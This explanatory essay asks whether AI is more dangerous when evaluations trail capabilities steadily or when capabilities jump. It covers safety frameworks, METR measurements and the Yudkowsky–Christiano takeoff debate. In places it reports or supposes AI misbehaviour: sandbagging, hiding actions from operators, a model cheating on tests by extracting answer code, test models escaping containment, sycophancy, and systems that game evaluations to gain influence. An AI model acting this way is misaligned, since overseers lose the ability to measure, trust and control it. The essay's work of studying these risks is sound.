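# Is AI more dangerous when evaluations trail steadily behind capabilities or when capabilities jump?

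## What the two scenarios are

AI developers and governments use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to decide how much protection a new AI model needs. Dangerous-capability evaluations look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model scores above a level the developer set beforehand, the developer adds safeguards before going further; otherwise, work continues. This system depends on tests revealing a dangerous ability soon after a model acquires it.

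In a persistent lag, capabilities grow smoothly while the tests trail them by a roughly constant number of months. In a jump, one new model exceeds the earlier trend by many months of normal progress, which can put that model well beyond anything the testers had prepared for.

Much of AI safety policy now depends on such tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was an early frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) describes its commitments as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company should bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The first version also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre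 GovAI. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them. Governments also test models, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar body.

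OpenAI's model Astra is a recent case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, said that after internal tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human help. Earlier models had reached only the level below, "High". OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections. If the tests had shown a lower level of capability, OpenAI's own rules would not have required the extra protections.

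### What a test can show

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind designs a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer works out how a bad actor could cause severe harm, identifies the abilities that would make this possible, chooses tasks as proxies for those abilities, and sets the score at which misuse becomes feasible. That score marks the danger threshold, the level of capability above which a model is too dangerous without stronger safeguards. If a model stays below it, the developer can make an "inability" safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe because it cannot cause that harm.

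The same model may be past the danger threshold for one user and well short of it for another. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Those constraints differ from user to user, since a state laboratory already has materials and staff that a novice lacks.

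An inability argument requires an upper bound on what a model can do, which tests cannot easily establish. When a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much, which is a lower bound. When it fails, they know only that it failed under those conditions, not that it cannot do the task at all. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current methods cannot establish an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do.

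This drawing-out is called elicitation. It covers the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and the scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model work in steps and use other programs. Elicitation can greatly affect results. In one of Barnett and Thiergart's examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Another team then put the same model in better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, cites similar work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found that differences due to elicitation were much larger on certain tasks than differences between model versions.

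OpenAI accepts the point. Its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, replies that the whole point of the tests is to find an upper bound. That is right for the decision about safeguards, because nobody can justify leaving them off by showing the least that a model can do.

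But the upper bound need not be absolute when the concern is human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers in principle need only be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and that testers can give themselves advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. How hard testers must try depends on the attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) allows limited elicitation if the concern is amateurs and calls for a more thorough effort if the concern is skilled groups. None of this helps with a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the tests (known as sandbagging).

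Even the lower bound has to be measured with care, because a model can cheat on the test. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating.

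The capability gap is the difference between what the most capable existing model can do and what tests have shown it can do. The evaluation lag is how long a capability exists before tests reveal it. Both are narrower than the "evaluation gap" that Bengio and colleagues describe, which is the failure of pre-release tests to predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Test scores often overstate a model's usefulness because real work is more complicated than test tasks. Tests can also miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

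Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change fast, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. A persistent lag lengthens the wait by a fairly predictable amount, whereas a jump can suddenly turn a reasonable decision to wait into a bad one.

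### The shape of progress and the position of the tests

Capabilities can grow smoothly or in jumps, and in either case the tests can keep up with the best models or lag behind them. It is easy to confuse how capabilities grow with whether the tests keep up.

METR's main measure, the time horizon, is an example of capabilities growing smoothly while the tests roughly kept up. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times or estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of software tasks, runs the model six times on each, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons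 rose along a steady exponential through 2025. For most of that time, the set contained enough hard tasks to separate one model from the next.

Anthropic's experience with biology looks like the scenario in which capabilities grow steadily and evaluations trail behind. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. To get out of this "zone of ambiguity", as Anthropic calls it, the company supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, largely because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

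Astra is the closest example of a capability jump that tests detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities", and the company's tests detected this almost four weeks before release. The example is imperfect because OpenAI did not estimate how many months of normal progress the step represents. The move from High to Critical also does not show whether capabilities jumped, since steady progress crosses thresholds too.

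The clearest case of a jump that tests miss is hypothetical. Testers usually look for a precursor capability, a weaker ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one and warn of it. Barnett and Thiergart describe how the dangerous ability can instead arrive with the precursor, or without it, leaving no warning period. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. This may have been a similar case, but a failure of containment does not prove that capabilities broke from their trend.

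| | Tests level with the best models | Tests behind the best models |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth progress** | Time horizons through 2025: METR could measure most new models as they came | Biology: stronger models existed before Anthropic had the results of its laboratory trial |
| **Jump** | Astra in 2026: OpenAI detected a large step in cyber ability before release | Hypothetical case from Barnett and Thiergart: a dangerous ability appears with no precursor |

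A persistent lag belongs in the top right cell. A jump may fall in either cell of the bottom row, and the danger differs considerably between them. A field also moves between cells over time. METR's series, for example, has been drifting from the left column towards the right. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its 2026 task set, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

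The two scenarios are distinct from "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", which describe how quickly, in calendar time, AI as a whole goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. A jump is a large step in capability from one model to the next. Shah and colleagues treat speed and step size separately. They find it plausible that AI will speed up AI research and start a runaway feedback loop, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems, and they don't assume any limit on that speed. But they do assume approximate continuity, meaning that general ability makes no large leaps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually.

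A fast takeoff can therefore consist of many small steps in quick succession, without any jump. Evaluations would still fall further behind, because a lag of four months would span many more of those steps than it does now. A single model could also jump in one field, such as hacking, during a takeoff that takes decades. The proviso about inputs matters too. If a developer used twenty times as much computing power for one model as for the last, the new model might fall exactly on the curve of ability against inputs, but testers would still see a jump.

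### A lag in months and a gap in ability

When evaluations trail capabilities by a constant number of months, the difference between the measured and true time horizons still grows as models improve. If the time horizon of the best model doubles every *d* months and the tests run *L* months behind, the tests show the best model's horizon from *L* months ago, which is today's horizon divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). If both *d* and *L* are four months, the true horizon is always twice what the tests show.

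The gap in hours keeps growing. When the tests show a horizon of 1 hour, the best model can manage 2-hour tasks, so the tests understate its horizon by 1 hour. Sixteen months and four doublings later, the tests show 16 hours and the best model reaches 32. The lag is still four months and the factor is still two, but the gap is now 16 hours, or two working days. METR's figures cover a similar range, from about 4 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model. Tests one doubling behind would have understated the first model's horizon by about 2 minutes and the second's by 160 minutes.

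The factor stays constant only while the doubling time does. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. For a 120-day lag, the factor is about 1.5 at the slowest of these rates and about 2.5 at the fastest. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months from METR's update of November 2026, which would make the factor a little over two.

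It is unclear how much the growing gap in hours matters. If tests lag by four months, they will reveal that a model can carry out an attack four months after the first model could, whether the attack would take a human expert 2 hours, 20 or 200. No single danger therefore goes unnoticed for longer as the gap grows. But if harmful tasks are about equally common at every length, there are sixteen times as many between 16 and 32 hours as between 1 and 2. If they get rarer as tasks get longer, the number may hardly grow. METR's tasks are not enough to tell which is true, since they are mostly self-contained software work. Whether the gap grows at all also depends on the scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, the same lag might be a constant number of points.

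Response time is how long it takes to put safeguards in place after detecting a dangerous capability, and developers may keep building stronger models during that time. Overshoot is how far a model's true capability lies above the danger threshold. If capability doubles every four months, and the lag and response time are four months each, the best model is at four times the threshold by the time safeguards are in place. A jump worth twelve months of progress takes a model from just under the threshold to eight times the threshold at once, even if developers detect it the same day. Developers can allow for lag and response time by setting the trigger, the observable condition that obliges them to act, some distance below the danger threshold. That distance is the safety buffer, and it works as long as no model jumps past it.

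### What "more dangerous" could mean

One way to compare the scenarios is by expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Another is by the worst case alone, meaning the largest loss that could occur. A third is by the chance of irreversible loss, which counts only outcomes from which people could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

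Which scenario is more dangerous can depend on how danger is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years a persistent lag lets through ten incidents that each cause 1 unit of harm, while a jump has a 5% chance of causing 100 units and otherwise causes none. The lag has the higher expected harm, 10 units to 5, but the jump could do more harm in the worst case. If only the 100-unit loss is irreversible, then only the jump risks irreversible loss. But if each of the ten lag incidents also has a 1% chance of growing into such a loss, the combined chance is nearly 10%, about twice that of the jump. Any comparison has to cover the same period for both scenarios, because small risks add up when they recur.

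Developers' policies mix these standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm by size: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A 2025 revision added a test for which capabilities count. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, so a sudden disaster can qualify even if people could recover from it.

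The answer also depends on whether we are asking how much harm a jump would do if it happened, or how much harm to expect given how likely one is. The risk matrices in some developers' frameworks rank risks by likelihood and impact together. By that measure, a jump could be much worse than a lag and still deserve less preparation if it is improbable enough. By contrast, Anthropic's laboratory trial suggests that evaluations already trail capabilities, at least in biology.

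## The case that a sudden jump is more dangerous

People who fear a jump more than a lag are mostly thinking about how much harm a jump would do if it came, and less about how likely it is. Their argument runs like this:

1. Developers learn to make a model safe largely by working with slightly weaker models.
2. A jump skips those slightly weaker models.
3. Some failures are irreversible.
4. After a jump, therefore, the first real test of a capability can also be its first disaster.

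The argument holds even if the tests are good. A developer could know everything about its current model and still have nothing ready for the next one if that model is a year's progress ahead.

### Practice on weaker models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the kind of learning that a sudden jump could prevent. The company began limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks and saw failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. It paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, worked to reduce the model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission, and added monitoring that covers a whole sequence of actions. Then it restored limited access. OpenAI found that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

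OpenAI's tests were behind its model, but the company recovered because it could still stop and rebuild after the failures. If the model had been a year more advanced, staff would have first seen this kind of failure in a system that could do much more damage.

Weaker models can also help directly with aligning stronger ones, that is, making them behave as their developers intend. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), a post that tries to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy from the outside, argues that this is more likely to work if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. Its example is using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. After a jump, the best model available to help is much less capable than the one that needs aligning.

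### Yudkowsky and Christiano on weaker predecessors

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have AI that is merely very powerful. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the essay line by line in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in a chat. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky forecasts that growth will stay at about 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds.

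Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that the fatal system will have predecessors, but he denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. His favourite example is chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He also says that there was an almost critical nuclear pile only an hour before the first critical one.

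He makes a similar point about AI that improves AI. In a nuclear chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 10,000 generations if the factor is 0.999, but will have grown to about 22 million neutrons if the factor is 1.001. If self-improvement works like this, an AI that is mediocre at it might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it, and an hour is too little time to build safeguards.

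Concealment is another of Yudkowsky's thresholds. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has every reason to behave, because its operators would catch it otherwise, but an AI that can hide everything is free to act. A slight increase in ability can therefore change its behaviour completely. Yudkowsky grants that some part of the process is always continuous, but says that "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." Operators who judged the AI by the good conduct of the weaker system would wrongly expect that conduct to continue.

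Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better at it could go unused for a very long time, whereas AI companies want useful systems and will look for such changes. He similarly attributes the sudden success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led. Once an industry has invested trillions, he expects few cheap leaps to remain, though he says he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also argues that if some system could improve itself to the point of catastrophe in a day, a system from years earlier could have done so in a month and would have reached that point first.

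Christiano puts the AlphaGo leap at "more like a few years" of progress, which is a very large jump by the standards of AI testing. His reply is a reason to think such jumps will be rare in a crowded industry, but it doesn't settle how bad one would be.

The chat settled little. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until sudden death, and that "these worlds look the same until you are dead." Alexander is not convinced by the analogy to a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction below the critical factor dies out because neutrons disappear, but an AI's improvements to itself don't disappear, so any AI that can keep improving is already "critical" in some sense, and what matters is how quickly it improves. Although Christiano expects steady growth, he gave a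 fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Alexander also describes how a smooth curve can feel like a jump. In his example, an AI's effective IQ grows at a constant rate, tripling every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a third-tier journal publishes a paper about it, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes.

Much of Yudkowsky's case is of this kind. A model can cross the concealment threshold, or the point where self-improvement takes off, while its capabilities still follow the earlier trend exactly. Those arguments are reasons to fear thresholds, which are just as dangerous when progress is smooth and the tests are late. They also weaken the case against jumps in one respect. If the good behaviour of weaker models misleads us about stronger ones, we lose less than it seems when a jump skips the weaker models.

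Anyone who thinks a jump is much worse than a lag has to believe that there will be a moment when failure is fatal and that practice before that moment helps. Christiano holds both beliefs in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try but, unlike Yudkowsky, expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

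### What precursor tests take for granted

Barnett and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, make a narrower argument about precursors that does not depend on runaway self-improvement. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes developers' plans to treat precursor abilities as a warning and, if a model ever shows one, to stop until they have precautions in place.

Testing for precursor capabilities assumes that the gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, in both time and computing power, is large enough for evaluators to detect the precursor first. The first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks discussed this safety buffer explicitly, and OpenAI's relied on one implicitly.

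Suppose, for illustration, that the precursor normally appears six months before the dangerous ability and that evaluators test the latest model every two months. They see the precursor at most two months late, which leaves at least four months to act. If the gap is only one month, both can appear between two rounds of tests, but testing more often would fix that.

Now suppose that the current model falls just short of the precursor and the next model is twelve months of progress ahead. The new model arrives with both abilities, already six months past the danger threshold. Weekly tests would not have helped, because there was no model in between to test, except perhaps the new one partway through training.

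Barnett and Thiergart give several ways this could happen. A third factor might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. A research breakthrough might bypass the expected order. A better way of drawing out a model's abilities could raise both at once without a new model. The scaffolding that made GPT-4 Turbo so much better at exploiting memory flaws was a small example of this. Evaluators would also need to track everything that makes models more capable, including data quality and algorithms, because an algorithmic advance can produce a dangerous ability without more computing power.

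*Declare and Justify* questions whether forecasters could earn trust by getting their predictions right for a few years, because few generations of models may remain before dangerous ones arrive.

So nobody has justified the assumption, though it may still be true. Some abilities do seem to come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But developers use the assumption to argue that it is safe to carry on, so the burden of proof is on them.

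How much the missing warning matters depends on where the harm would come from. If the danger is criminals misusing the model, thorough tests of the finished model can still find the new ability, and the developer can then add protections or decide not to release it, roughly as OpenAI did with Astra. Disaster would come before a test reveals the ability only if someone steals the model or the tests miss the ability. If the danger is the model acting against its developer's wishes, testing the finished model may be too late. Barnett and Thiergart think that training such a model and using it internally could be enough to cause a loss of control.

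### Failures with no second try

Scientists usually get to fail and try again. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) illustrates what they would lose without retries using the activation function, a small piece of mathematics inside neural networks. For decades most networks used sigmoids, which are complicated and fragile and pass training signals poorly through many layers. ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero, is much simpler and works far better, but the field took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky expects developers to have only the equivalent of sigmoids for alignment when they reach "the first critical try".

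If he is right about the critical try, a jump does harm by reducing the number of survivable attempts before that try. It also makes the critical try harder to recognise, and a developer that expects an ordinary improvement will take ordinary precautions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such a moment is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it is not yet known whether the true risk is zero. They argue that organisations require a system to work reliably on less critical tasks before they trust it with consequential decisions. If a robot tried to steal paperclips when asked to fetch them as fast as possible, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

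This reply to the case against jumps is stronger than it may look. It suggests that developers can learn from a strong model while it has little power, so they do not always need a weaker model. Even a model whose capabilities jumped unexpectedly could start with small jobs.

But the developer has to know that the model needs this treatment, and the small jobs have to stay small. The escape from a test environment that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 makes that harder to take for granted. The model must also behave the same way when the stakes rise, and Yudkowsky's concealment example calls that into question. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and say that defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internals. Those advantages are real, but a jump leaves developers less time to turn them into working methods.

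### Why smooth progress might be safe even with late tests

People who think sudden jumps are more dangerous also argue that people can cope with smooth progress even when tests lag behind, because surprises will usually be somewhat stronger versions of things they have already seen.

OpenAI has come to share this view. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive in a single sudden jump. If it did, developers could prepare only by treating current systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its 2019 model GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It therefore releases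 models step by step and studies what happens, an approach it calls iterative deployment.

The same page admits that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that OpenAI does not make clear what it means by "continuous", and that its plan for surviving superintelligence relies on assumptions it has not proved. If "continuous" means only that each model has a predecessor, Yudkowsky would agree that development is continuous. That would not be reassuring, because iterative deployment needs predecessors that fail in similar ways at lower stakes.

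The 2023 post on slow, continuous takeoff argues that slow progress makes bootstrapping easier and gives governments time to draft rules and ordinary people time to adapt. It also argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and regulators can respond to systems that already exist.

The danger of a jump might, strangely, be a reason to develop AI faster now. Developers may build up an "overhang", a stock of computing power or other resources that they could put into AI but have not yet used. If a pause adds to the overhang, ending the pause could cause a jump, so it might be safer to use the overhang up now. Neither of the post's two writers fully accepts this argument, and a commenter objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology.

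The commenter nevertheless supports acceleration, using made-up odds. In a world with a fast takeoff and hard alignment, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In a world where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, it raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Nearly all of that difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, for which the commenter gives no evidence. In the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, another reader estimates that three years of work with near-human AI would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. This is also one person's judgement, but it suggests how much someone who takes the danger seriously might value a gradual approach.

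Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they think both benefits and harms come mainly from use, which spreads slowly. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, factories had electric dynamos but had gained little productivity from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. A jump in the laboratory would therefore reach most of the economy gradually.

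That is much less help against deliberate attacks, as the two concede in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). An attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or rebuild a factory. Against misuse, the two rely on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, paying people who report software flaws, and using AI to probe the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

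Unlike precursor tests, these measures do not depend on predicting when a capability will arrive, so they would also help after a jump, but only to the extent that they were already in place. Kapoor and Narayanan call government efforts so far "underwhelming" and recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites before defences caught up.

Another weakness of learning from use is that people can only learn from failures they notice. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had been using part of the answer. The failure was discovered because patients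 with sepsis get visibly ill and hospitals can count them. If an attacker quietly uses a model to break into a network, or a model hides what it is doing, there may be nothing to count, and people then won't learn from the failure even if progress is smooth. Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that better monitoring will reveal more failures, as it may have done at OpenAI, but then the safety of smooth progress depends on the monitoring as well as the pace.

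### A jump at a single developer

A jump might have one advantage over smooth progress. It may happen in one place, and one model on one company's computers ought to be easier to contain than twenty models around the world. Alexander points out that in a fast takeoff a single group could have complete control of the process and, if it is careful, could do everything right without having to persuade anyone else. In a slow takeoff, many companies and governments have similar systems, and nobody is in charge. The 2023 post also lists the larger number of developers and the wider spread of powerful models as disadvantages of smooth progress.

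For misuse, this is a serious point. If the developer notices the jump before release, it can give defenders early access and keep everyone else out for a while. That head start probably won't last long. Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months, and that models anyone can download are also only months behind. They add that if society relies on containment and neglects resilience, the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks." Theft could end the head start sooner. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion from 2024 that a determined state could already steal the leading developers' models.

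Containment protects less against a model that acts on its own, because the one developer that has the model is also the one exposed to it. The outcome then depends on whether that developer realises what it has built, and it is least likely to realise this after a jump. Yudkowsky adds that a cautious developer may only delay the danger, because he expects somebody else to go ahead if it backs off and cannot align the system.

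Even so, some people who worry about both scenarios find the smooth one more frightening. Alexander ends with a commenter, Raemon, who argues that in a smooth takeoff nobody can count on the strategic situation staying the same long enough to carry out a plan. "Dumb, boring" systems might also kill everyone before a superintelligence could.

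## The case that a persistent lag is more dangerous

Four arguments can be made that a persistent lag is more dangerous than a jump. First, each new model goes into use before anyone knows everything it can do, so small risks add up. Second, regular tests that find nothing alarming make the testing system appear to work. Third, no single advance in capability is large enough to justify stopping. Fourth, by the time tests reveal a danger, people may rely on the models too much to give them up. The first argument is about probability, while the others try to explain why people would fail to act.

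### Small risks that add up

Suppose that developers release 20 models during a lag, and that each has a 2% chance of causing a disaster before tests reveal what it can do. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If a single jump carries a 20% risk, the lag is more likely to end in disaster, even though each release carries only a tenth of the jump's risk.

These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. The table shows the chance of at least one disaster for other values.

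| Risk per release | 10 releases | 20 releases | 40 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| **1%** | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| **2%** | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| **5%** | 40% | 64% | 87% |

If each of 20 releases under the lag carries a risk of about 1.1%, the total risk is about 20%, the same as for the jump. A risk that looks negligible for one release may therefore not be negligible over a long series. But nobody can measure such risks well enough to tell 1% from 2%, so the arithmetic cannot show which scenario is worse.

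The comparison also assumes that the jump is certain to happen and that every other release in that scenario is safe. If the jump has only a one in four chance of happening, the risk from it falls from 20% to 5%. If the jump does happen and the 19 ordinary releases around it carry a 0.5% risk each, the total risk rises from 20% to 27%.

A deeper problem is that the risks are not independent. Multiplying them together assumes that each release carries a 2% risk even after all the earlier ones have passed safely. But suppose there is a 10% chance that models of this kind can cause a disaster, in which case each release has a 20% risk, and a 90% chance that they can't. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the chance of at least one disaster in 20 releases is now only about 10%. After ten safe releases, the risk from the next one is about 0.2%, because the safe releases are evidence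 that the models are harmless.

People who worry about a lag can reply that the twentieth model is much more capable than the first, so the safety of early models says little about later ones. Suppose the risk of disaster rises steadily from 0.1% for the first release to 3.9% for the twentieth. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one disaster is still 33%. But there is about a 90% chance that the first ten releases all pass safely, and the next ten then carry a 26% risk of at least one disaster. A developer who took the early record as proof of safety would relax while the risk was growing.

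### Calm results from late tests

A test can miss a dangerous model, so how much a negative result should reassure people depends on what share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, a negative result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If the test has fallen behind and catches only 20%, a negative result lowers it only to about 8%. Someone who assumes the test still catches 95% will underestimate the danger by a factor of about fifteen. Repeating the test won't help much, because it will probably miss the same things again.

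When evaluations steadily trail capabilities, they can miss a dangerous capability in every new model. Each reassuring result also seems to confirm the previous ones, so confidence in the tests may grow even though they are out of date. A test result that misses a sudden jump is just as misleading, but it does not build up the same record of apparent success.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, is a small example of false reassurance. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and chose to trust the good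 results. It completed the release on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

This was a failure to test behaviour, and it involved no dangerous capability. Still, OpenAI trusted good scores over a correct suspicion, as people who worry about false reassurance would expect. It has since promised to block launches over such suspicions even when the scores look good. It also warns, "Sometimes our evals will lag behind what we learn in practice."

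The same case can support the opposite view, since real use revealed within two days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI withdrew the update and began adding tests for sycophancy. But users can see flattery for themselves, whereas ordinary users would probably never find out that a model could help someone design a pathogen.

Christiano (2019) describes a worse kind of false reassurance in *What failure looks like*. He worries that machine learning will produce systems that seek influence. Such systems would do well in training and in tests, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Unless they are very careful, their tests may select the systems that are best at passing them. This could also happen before a jump, but a long series of releases allows more rounds of selection.

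False reassurance is much less of a problem if everyone knows how far the tests lag behind capabilities, because developers can then build the lag into their safety buffer. A known, stable lag might therefore be safer than even a small unexpected jump.

The lag is hard to correct for because reassuring test results don't show how long it is. Testers can measure it only after they detect an ability and work out when models first had it. By then the lag may have changed, so a developer could be applying an outdated estimate to a new model.

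### No single step worth stopping for

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN started its Large Hadron Collider, physicists examined fears that it might create something that would destroy the Earth. Both projects had one obvious moment of possible danger, and physicists studied the risk carefully beforehand. They concluded that the danger was not real, so neither case shows whether the project would have stopped if the answer had been less clear.

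Gradual progress is not necessarily safer than a jump to the same level of capability. When danger builds up slowly, no single release stands out, and developers may take less care over each small step than they would over a large one. Each harmless release also makes it easier to dismiss the next warning as alarmist, even though the risk may be higher than before.

Some people who make this argument still think slow takeoff is safer overall, because engineers moving in small steps are more likely to catch a problem in time and outsiders have longer to restrain an unsafe project. The argument is a warning that these advantages depend on competent institutions, and perhaps on luck, but it does not show that people should prefer a jump.

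Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would create clear moments for decision. When a model crossed one, the company would use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. Anthropic found instead that some models clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could be sure whether they had crossed it. The company added the relevant safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertainty left it with a weak case for action across the industry. One developer could therefore act without a decisive moment while the costs were reasonable, but persuading everyone else was much harder. Anthropic expects that some of the stricter safeguards needed for stronger models may be impossible without collective action.

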